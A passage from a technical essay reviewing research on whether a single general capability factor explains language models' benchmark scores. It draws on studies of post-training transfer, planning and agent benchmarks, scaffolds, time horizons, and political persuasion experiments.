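Size and post-training seem to affect different factors. Hardy and colleagues fitted a bifactor model, with a general factor and a separate factor for each of six benchmarks, to more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They then estimated how each factor varies with the number of parameters and with the entries' labels, allowing for differences between submitters. The table shows some of the estimates, each on its factor's own scale. "Soft reasoning" is the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories.

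| | General | Instruction following | Soft reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Label: chat template or instruction tuning | −0.22 | +1.82 | −1.03 |
| Label: chat model | −1.05 | −0.84 | +0.52 |
| Label: pretrained only | −1.19 | −0.86 | +0.70 |

Larger models score higher on the general factor but follow instructions no better than that factor predicts. Models labelled as using chat templates or instruction tuning have a large advantage in instruction following and a small disadvantage on the general factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest that techniques for making models follow instructions may impair more flexible reasoning. However, the estimate for soft reasoning is the least stable of the three estimates, scoring 0.47 on a stability index from 0 to 1, compared with 0.99 for instruction following.

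If we add the coefficients for each entry's labels, post-training for chat goes with a large gain in instruction following and almost no change in the general factor. For an entry with both chat labels, the coefficients on the general factor add up to −1.27, close to the −1.19 for an entry labelled "pretrained only". On instruction following, the corresponding figures are +0.98 and −0.86. The figure of −0.22 is therefore not a measure of the damage that instruction tuning does to a pretrained model.

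All these figures compare different leaderboard entries, not one model before and after training. The models people choose to tune may differ from the rest in ways the labels don't record. A better comparison would pair each tuned model with the model it came from and measure the change in every factor.

If the pattern holds in such pairs, it would be evidence against co-elicitation. Model size has the clearest link to the general factor, but a developer working with a finished model can change only its post-training, which on this leaderboard is mostly associated with a specific factor.

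### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model equal preparation and found that the correlations between benchmarks became stronger. The correlations should have weakened if companies' preparation for popular benchmarks had inflated the general factor.

They took 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, making 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on the same benchmark's test questions. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

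| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First component's share of variance, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share of variance, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Without ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means that they do so for 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Each model had seen more of some kinds of task than of others, and this unequal preparation had evidently obscured much of what the models had in common. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so some of the agreement reflects differences in size. But the range was the same before fine-tuning, so it can't easily explain the increase.

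The common element seems to exist before the fine-tuning. Among models without instruction tuning, ranking them by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning gave much the same order as ranking them by their benchmark scores afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. The first component also correlates with the amount of computation in pretraining. These results suggest that some models can reach higher scores than others on nearly every task in the set once they are trained for that task.

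Shared potential is good evidence for a general factor, but it isn't evidence that one elicitation step raises several abilities. The study trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark and tested that copy only on that benchmark, so the 24 improved scores in a model's row of the table come from 24 different copies.

Suppose that one model could reach 80% on both coding and law with the right training, and another could reach 60% on both. Potential in coding then correlates perfectly with potential in law across the two models. But if the developer of the stronger model trains it only on coding, its law score may stay at 55%. Researchers could test whether training on one subject improves others by running each fine-tuned copy on the other 23 benchmarks, for example by checking whether a copy trained on medical questions gets better at mathematics.

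Some of what fine-tuning adds may only be familiarity with a type of task. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared models with almost no labelled data. They first used reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, then trained each model on the benchmark's questions without answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most frequent answer.

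In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original model by an average of 27 percentage points. After Wang and Heckel gave all of them this preparation, the gap almost disappeared. A version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept some of its advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. The original model didn't just memorise questions, because it did about as well on the half of the benchmark kept out of its training. But it may have learned some real mathematics during training, and so caught up with the fine-tuned versions by learning what they already knew. The experiment can't distinguish this from familiarity with the task, but it does show that several mathematics scores can rise together for a reason that might have nothing to do with planning or persuasion.

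### Predicting the gain from step-by-step reasoning

General capability might also determine how much a model gains from elicitation. Ruan and colleagues tested whether weak models' results could predict how much stronger models would gain from chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. This kind of prompting shows a model worked examples and gets it to reason step by step before answering.

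They summarised each model by three principal components of its scores on other benchmarks, leaving out GSM8K itself. With these components as $S_m$, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy}_m = \sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha)$$

once for scores with ordinary prompts and once for scores with chain-of-thought. The gap between the two curves is the predicted gain. They fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more training computation than Llama-2-7B, then checked them on 30 that had used more. The predictions were accurate for the stronger models, and more reliable than predictions from model size or training computation. Stronger models gained more from chain-of-thought. The further gain from sampling five answers and taking the most common one grew less with capability.

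A model's scores on other benchmarks help predict what this kind of prompt will achieve. With chain-of-thought, GSM8K scores depended much more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on HumanEval, a test of programming. Improving on commonsense tests such as Winogrande didn't necessarily increase the gain. This doesn't look like a simple rise in the general factor, because raising $g$ by the same amount in every model would shift the curve without changing how much each benchmark contributes to the prediction. The exact weights are uncertain with so few models, but they suggest that the prompt lets a model use particular abilities it already has when doing arithmetic.

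The experiment also measured the gain on one benchmark at a time. A developer could use the results to estimate how much chain-of-thought will help a new model with arithmetic, but they don't show whether a model that gains a lot in arithmetic also gains in anything else.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Experiments on reasoning training come closer to testing co-elicitation, because they train a model on one subject and then test it on many. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, once by supervised fine-tuning to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and once by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers.

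Both methods improved its mathematics, but they had very different effects on other tasks. After reinforcement learning, the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, and IFEval stayed at about 70%. After supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, LiveCodeBench fell to 21.9% and IFEval to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 publicly available models. So the effect of mathematics post-training on other abilities depends on the training method, even with the same model and problems.

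To measure how far the gains spread, they took the percentage improvement on each benchmark relative to its starting score and averaged these within each group:

$$\text{Transferability Index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other benchmarks}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

The model trained with reinforcement learning has a reported figure of 79.6% for other reasoning tasks, but most of that comes from one benchmark, so it is weaker evidence for a shared ability than it looks. On ACPBench, which covers actions, their consequences and plans, the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a fivefold relative gain, compared with at most 37% on each of the other three reasoning benchmarks.

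That starting score is suspiciously low. Cheng and colleagues tested the same original model on ACPBench and got 54.3%, probably because they asked the questions or marked the answers differently. If we replace only the 10.7% with their figure, the index falls to about 14%. The model may well have known how to answer most of these questions before any training on mathematics. The index also comes to 741.5% for a model that learned from short worked solutions, even though that model got worse at programming, because it made the same jump on ACPBench and improved very little in mathematics.

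Cheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two models from different companies, using 48,000 mathematics problems for both. ToolUse tests whether a model can call outside software correctly.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Gemma-3-12B before | Gemma-3-12B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
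| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The full set has twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, not counting two that measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Qwen improved on eight of the twelve and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the twelve, including planning, where Qwen gained 11.8 points and Gemma lost 4.3.

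Some of these changes are small enough to be noise. Gemma is also a weak test of transfer because it gained only two points on MATH-500, which left little improvement to transfer. It had already been instruction-tuned, whereas Qwen had not, and an untuned model has more to gain from just learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Still, a rise in a general factor alone couldn't have lowered Qwen's ToolUse score by 8.2 points while raising its planning score by 11.8, so other changes must have outweighed whatever the factor contributed.

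Progress in mathematics was also a poor predictor of progress elsewhere during training. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps and used them to predict its scores up to step 350. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

**Choosing between strategies.** Cheng and colleagues explain their results by separating the choice of a strategy from the work of carrying it out. Training on mathematics rewards the strategies that solve mathematics problems, and the model then uses them more often on similar-looking problems in other subjects. In the simplest case of their theory, the model keeps only the strategies that the training favours most for a problem like this one. Call these $S$, call the strategies that would actually solve the problem $M$, and let $\pi_0$ be the original model's probability of choosing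 a strategy. The trained model then picks a working strategy with probability

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose that on some type of question a model tries every possibility 50% of the time, uses algebra 30% of the time and recalls a similar example 20% of the time. Training then rewards the first two strategies equally, and the model stops using the third. It now uses algebra on 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of these questions, so it does better where only algebra works. Where only recalling an example works, its chance of picking the right strategy falls from 20% to zero. Both changes happen without the model learning anything new about carrying out any of the strategies.

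To see whether real models behave like this, Cheng and colleagues had another language model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. Over up to sixteen attempts per question, the average number of strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that none of the original model's sixteen attempts had used. Those may be new strategies, or ones the original model would have used with more attempts.

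This account is closer to Thomson's theory of overlapping elements than to the idea of a single ability. Gains from an elicitation step spread to other tasks if those tasks need the strategies the step rewards, and we can't infer which strategies a task needs from its loading on the general factor.

Reasoning for longer is one habit that could help with many tasks. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compares several ways of training a model on the same artificial reasoning problems. Under reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the model's responses grew to about 5,600 tokens, and it improved on other tasks too. Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 correct proofs taught the model to solve the artificial problems but didn't improve it on other tasks. Reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness didn't either, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain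 the wider improvement. The longer responses may explain it, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. If they do, gains should be larger on tasks where extra thought helps, such as planning, than on tasks that mostly require knowing a fact.

Even when gains spread, they may be modest. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) tested models trained only on mathematics and reports that reinforcement learning kept their skills more even than supervised fine-tuning did. The models' gains outside mathematics were limited, so reinforcement learning's main advantage was doing less damage to their skills.

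**Tasks without an answer key.** Transfer also depends on direction. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separately varies a model's training prompts and the source of its rewards, which was either a program that checks answers or a reward model, a second model that rates responses. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics itself. The reverse didn't hold. With a reward model, responses to open-ended requests kept improving, and they improved more when the training prompts were more open-ended. With an answer-checking program, the gains levelled off whatever the prompts.

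The two kinds of training produced different ratios of gains on mathematics to gains on open-ended tasks. Raising a single factor would have produced the same ratio in both cases, so at least one kind of training must have changed something more specific. The experiments covered small models giving single responses without extended reasoning, and the results may differ for long tasks. Persuasion has no answer key, so it probably resembles the open-ended tasks. If so, training a model on mathematics would be a poor way to make it more persuasive.

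## Planning

A model that moves a company's records to a new database has to plan the order of the steps and then execute each one correctly. A test that checks only whether the records arrived doesn't show whether a failure came from planning or execution. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an example from tests in which a model operates a computer's screen or a web browser. In March 2025, the best models could manage only tasks about fifty times shorter on these tests than in other fields. On OSWorld, one of these tests, 75% of the failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which a better plan wouldn't have fixed.

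The main kinds of planning test differ in how much execution they include:

| Test | What the model does | What carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Formal planning puzzles | Writes a complete list of actions | Nothing; a program checks the list |
| Long software tasks | Plans the work and does it | The model itself |
| Choice of experiments | Designs experiments and interprets the results | A separate coding agent |

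### Planning puzzles

In a simple formal planning puzzle, a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London and can drive only between connected cities. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably solve even puzzles this simple, and several influential studies concluded that the models couldn't plan.

That conclusion is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models working without tools to classical planners, programs built only to search for plans. The test used 360 new puzzles of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks to rearrange. A second version of each puzzle replaced meaningful names such as "truck" and "drive" with random strings.

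| | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped it there. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it failed only 7 of the 141 puzzles it had solved before.

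Even these puzzles involve a kind of execution. In the block puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This strategy takes little foresight, but the model has to write out a long list of moves, and one mistake makes the whole list invalid. The model's performance also varied a lot between kinds of puzzle. It solved all 45 in a set called Spanner but only 16 of 45 in one called Rovers, where the classical planners solved between 28 and 34.

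### Time horizons and general capability

The most widely used measure of how well models do long tasks is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on tasks that are mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

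Long tasks usually need some planning. In a typical one, the model debugs a complex system, and each fix reveals a problem it can understand only by considering what it has already tried. But a task's difficulty depends on much more than its length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

Ho and colleagues tested how well their general capability score predicts the time horizon. They fitted a straight line from the score to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, then tried it on the rest. The score explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for single benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched its index based on this score, the inputs did not include METR's results, so the match wasn't a result of including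 them.

The fitted line, with $C$ as capability on the original scale, is

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

It gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5. METR's figure for GPT-5 is 137 minutes. Lowering GPT-5's capability by 0.08 would remove the difference, and that is less than two months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for leading models.

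The 85% depends heavily on comparing very different models. Epoch AI warns that the wide range of release dates in METR's data inflates its correlations with other benchmarks. If the standard deviation of capability among the models were half as large, with the same scatter around the line, the explained variance would fall from 0.85 to about 0.21 while the unexplained variance stayed at 0.15. Capability would then explain just under 60% of the total variance.

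Time horizons also don't measure difficulty evenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Using a scaffold to raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and its chart stops in May 2026.

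A developer could also raise the time horizon without improving the model in general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the tasks METR used took between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Most of these were hacking challenges or machine-learning problems, which developers can target in post-training. A longer horizon could then reflect practice at these kinds of tasks more than better planning.

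### Forecasts from a general score

A harder test of the link is to predict agents' scores in advance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) did this using a general score for each model. It first compared several candidate predictors on six ordinary benchmarks, using older models to predict newer ones. The first principal component of models' scores on the other benchmarks had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for release date alone, so a general score carries information that release date doesn't.

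The actual forecasts used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two answers, because these were available for nearly all leading models. They projected the best rating forward in time and converted it into scores on two agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems) and Cybench (40 hacking challenges). The "low-elicitation" forecast assumed one simple scaffold, and the "high-elicitation" forecast assumed the best public ones.

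| | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result for a model released by then |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 76.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% (simple) or 66% (best) | 89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 76.4% in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which gives each model only a command line. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.5, 80.9%. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, reports the Cybench result for Opus 4.5, which covers 35 of the 40 challenges.

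Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for the best scaffolds was fairly accurate on software. They expected a score of 90% around March 2026, and *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from that April, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. They expected models with a simple scaffold to reach 90% only in January 2028, but ten models had passed it in Vals AI's tests by September 2026. On Cybench, their likely date for 90% was December 2026, and their 95% interval began in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 100% on the 35 challenges.

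Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the new reasoning models, which can make much better use of extra computation. This omission probably explains much of the error. Training for agent tasks may also have contributed by raising agents' scores faster than their ratings in ordinary conversation. We can't separate these causes using the forecast, because either of its steps could have failed. Ratings may have risen faster than expected, or models with a given rating may have become better agents.

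### What better scaffolds add

The difference between the simple and the best scaffold shrank much more than the forecast implied. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold known to use that model got 62.2%. The corresponding scores for Opus 4.5 are 76.4% and 80.9%. High scores leave less room for improvement, but the gain fell even in log-odds, from 1.21 to 0.27. Newer models may already do much of what once required a scaffold, such as writing a test before attempting a fix.

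Scaffolds still matter on harder problems. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 in a bare command-line scaffold and in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program:

| | Bare scaffold | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The smaller models gained the most, and the gap between the largest and smallest fell from 13 points to less than 3. Codex may have supplied some planning that the small models lacked. Or OpenAI may have trained all three to use its tools, in which case the bare scaffold had mainly hampered their execution.

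Vals AI found the opposite on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with only a command line and 76.4% in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with only a command line and 85.8% in Claude Code. Codex and Claude Code also cost less than half as much per problem, so the models probably did less work in them. If Codex had changed how well GPT-5.5 plans, the difference should have been largest on long problems. But on the 42 problems that would take a person one to four hours, GPT-5.5 solved about half either way.

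Some gains credited to a scaffold have other causes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits at the same time, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Repairs to faulty tests could explain some of the increase. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark flawed and has estimated that 5–10% of its problems contain errors, so the scores of 95% and above that several models now get are hard to interpret.

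A scaffold like Codex doesn't directly help on a knowledge test, because tools for editing files are no use for answering a multiple-choice question about biology. Its gains on software tasks are therefore poor evidence that general capability has risen, even if planning is part of what it improves.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates planning from execution by giving them to different models. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing which documents to train a small model on. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. Another program checks that the Researcher's descriptions leave no research decisions to the coding agent. Each attempt can use one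 high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the best attempt on each problem became the baseline. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is how efficiently a Researcher uses the chip compared with that baseline. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03, GPT-5's was 0.12 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 2.30. All of them had the same coding agent, so the differences come from choosing and interpreting experiments, and strong programming did not make up for weak planning.

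There is no sign that splitting the work hides much of the models' ability, even though the Researcher never sees the code. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 as the Researcher only and 0.80 when it did both jobs, though the confidence intervals are wide.

**General capability.** Jaffe and Sherburn compared the multipliers with the Epoch index. A straight line from the index to the logarithm of the multiplier explains 85% of the variance, the same share that Ho and colleagues found for time horizons. The same warning applies, because the models date from 2023 to 2026. Separate lines for the models before and after GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, explain 95%. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and has doubled with every 4.6 points since.

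The one-factor equation gives each benchmark one fixed loading, so a slope that more than triples is a problem for the equation. Developers may have started training models on research work, which would raise this ability beyond what general capability predicts. Jaffe and Sherburn think companies may not yet be training for this ability directly, and that it could be a by-product of general progress. The change in slope could also come from the scales, since a point on the index may not mean the same at 130 as at 155. The quality of the final results, ignoring how much computation they took, shows no clear break over time.

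Planning research also has parts that may improve at different rates. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the score of an experiment before seeing the result. The models' errors have fallen gradually since GPT-4 Turbo, and the best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise. In the transcripts, the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. The benchmark does not test the choice of problem. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented method.

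**More reasoning.** The same study gives the clearest evidence on elicitation, because it ran one model, Claude Opus 5.0, with different amounts of reasoning:

| Setting | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 |
| Maximum | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 |
| Maximum, with forced thinking | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 |

In the last setting, the model had to write at least 200,000 tokens before the scaffold let it idle while an experiment ran. The model then often predicted results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment and searched the literature more widely. These are planning habits, so the gain looks like better planning and not only more effort. On the six problems used for a direct comparison, the model was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with forced thinking as at the ordinary maximum setting, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18,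 so there may have been no gain.

More reasoning may also help a model judge other people's plans. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers held clear views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort, about what guessing would give. The researchers' own accuracy was estimated at 77%. With so few pairs, the gain amounts to about eleven more correct choices.

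### Planning gains and knowledge gains

If reasoning longer raised Opus 5.0's general capability, its scores on knowledge tests should have risen too. Going from low to maximum reasoning raised its compute multiplier 2.2-fold, which corresponds to a difference of about 5.3 points on the Epoch index across recent models. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that increase would take a model from 50% to 63%. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't run knowledge tests at each setting, so this prediction is untested. A much smaller gain on a test of facts would mean that the extra reasoning had helped planning in particular.

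The closest direct comparison is from Cheng and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's planning score and lowered Gemma's. Qwen's score also rose, and Gemma's also fell, on GPQA Diamond, which tests scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. In log-odds, the planning score changed 2.5 times as much as the GPQA Diamond score for Qwen and 2.1 times as much for Gemma.

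The proportional-gains test would predict similar ratios if both abilities depended on one factor. But two models are a very small sample, Gemma's losses could be noise, and Qwen got worse at using tools and following instructions during the same training. A developer can reasonably estimate a new model's planning ability from its general score, though with more error when the models compared are close in strength. A gain in planning from a scaffold or longer reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model's other abilities have improved.

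## Persuasion

In most persuasion experiments, researchers randomly assign participants either to read or discuss a model's argument for some policy, or to a control group. They then ask everyone how much they agree with the policy on a scale from 0 to 100. If agreement averages 55 among those given the argument and 45 in the control group, the model's persuasive effect is 10 percentage points.

The same design can measure behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with a model raised petition signing by 19.7 points. But it found no evidence of a correlation between effects on attitudes and on behaviour, so persuasion may not be a single ability.

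Many evaluators avoid the cost of human participants by having a second model rate the arguments or play the person being persuaded. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which larger models did better at influencing Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The results of such tests depend on what sways the second model, which may not be what sways people.

### Single messages and coherence

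In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, such as assisted suicide and foreign aid. Twenty-two were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave these the same instruction tuning so that differences in post-training wouldn't distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Most of the 25,982 participants read one message, and a control group read none.

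A model of average size in the sample moved people's views by 5.77 points. The effect rose by about 2.9 points with each tenfold increase in parameters (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of model size). Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which is probably at least forty times smaller.

Much of the advantage of larger models may come from basic coherence. The researchers gave each message one mark for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the correct side. Models that averaged two marks or fewer persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. After adjusting for these marks, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Message length, reading level and emotional or moral language didn't predict it either.

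Coherence is also necessary for nearly every benchmark. In a sample that includes models too weak to stay on topic, persuasion would therefore correlate with everything else, much as in Thomson's theory of overlapping elements. Among models that all write coherently, the correlation could be much weaker. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis and coherence rises with model size, which makes the two hard to separate.

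### Size, training and prompts in conversation

Conversation gives a model more chances to use its other abilities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model's size, post-training and prompt, and the information it received about the participant.

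The table shows what each change added. Most of the starting effects come from the journal version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

| Change | Starting effect | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.50 | 41% |
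| Reward model choosing replies, open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model choosing replies, developers' own models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |

The estimated effect of computation on persuasion depends on which models are included. Among open models with identical chat training, ten times the computation added 1.83 points. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it added 0.32 points (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although both are probably much larger models.

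The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.50-point difference in persuasiveness between them comes from post-training. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, gaining that much from size alone would take about 160 times the computation. Prompting the model to use facts and evidence raised persuasiveness by as much as a 28-fold increase in computation would. These figures are extrapolations from an uncertain slope, but they suggest that a developer can make a finished model much more persuasive with little additional computation.

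Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models directly for persuasion. Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Using a reward model worked better. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one.

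With this help, Llama-3.1-8B's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from the copy of GPT-4o that chose the replies, so the result doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model can do this alone. The method doesn't change the persuading model's parameters, although the paper calls it post-training. It works more like a scaffold that generates several attempts and selects the best.

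Most changes that increased persuasion also led models to make more factual claims. The number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among developers' own models. Prompts based on storytelling or moral appeals were less persuasive than the prompt to use facts, and some were less persuasive than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

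### Accuracy

Larger models with identical chat training were both more persuasive and more accurate, as a general factor would predict. But when Hackenburg and colleagues changed one model, or compared two versions of it, persuasion and accuracy often moved in opposite directions:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
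| Reward model, open Llama models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open Llama models | +0.26 | +4.9 |

The prompt to use facts also lowered the share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62% for the March version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, with about 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

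Models don't seem to persuade people by making false claims. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims may appear because a model trying to produce 25 factual claims in a short conversation runs out of accurate ones.

A rise in the general factor alone could not have lowered accuracy, so these changes must have done something else. However, accuracy in an argument depends partly on what a model tends to do. A model may use a figure that it can identify as doubtful, so the fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model had less knowledge.

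### Newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. They measured the share of participants who supported the model's position afterwards, compared with a control group. Their second experiment, in November 2025, gave half the conversations a plain instruction to persuade and half the prompt to use facts from the British study. The table shows the effects in percentage points:

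| | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 went from first to last when the prompt changed. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but GPT-4.1 dropped similarly in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, so the effect on OpenAI's models is probably real. A single capability score per model could not predict both rankings.

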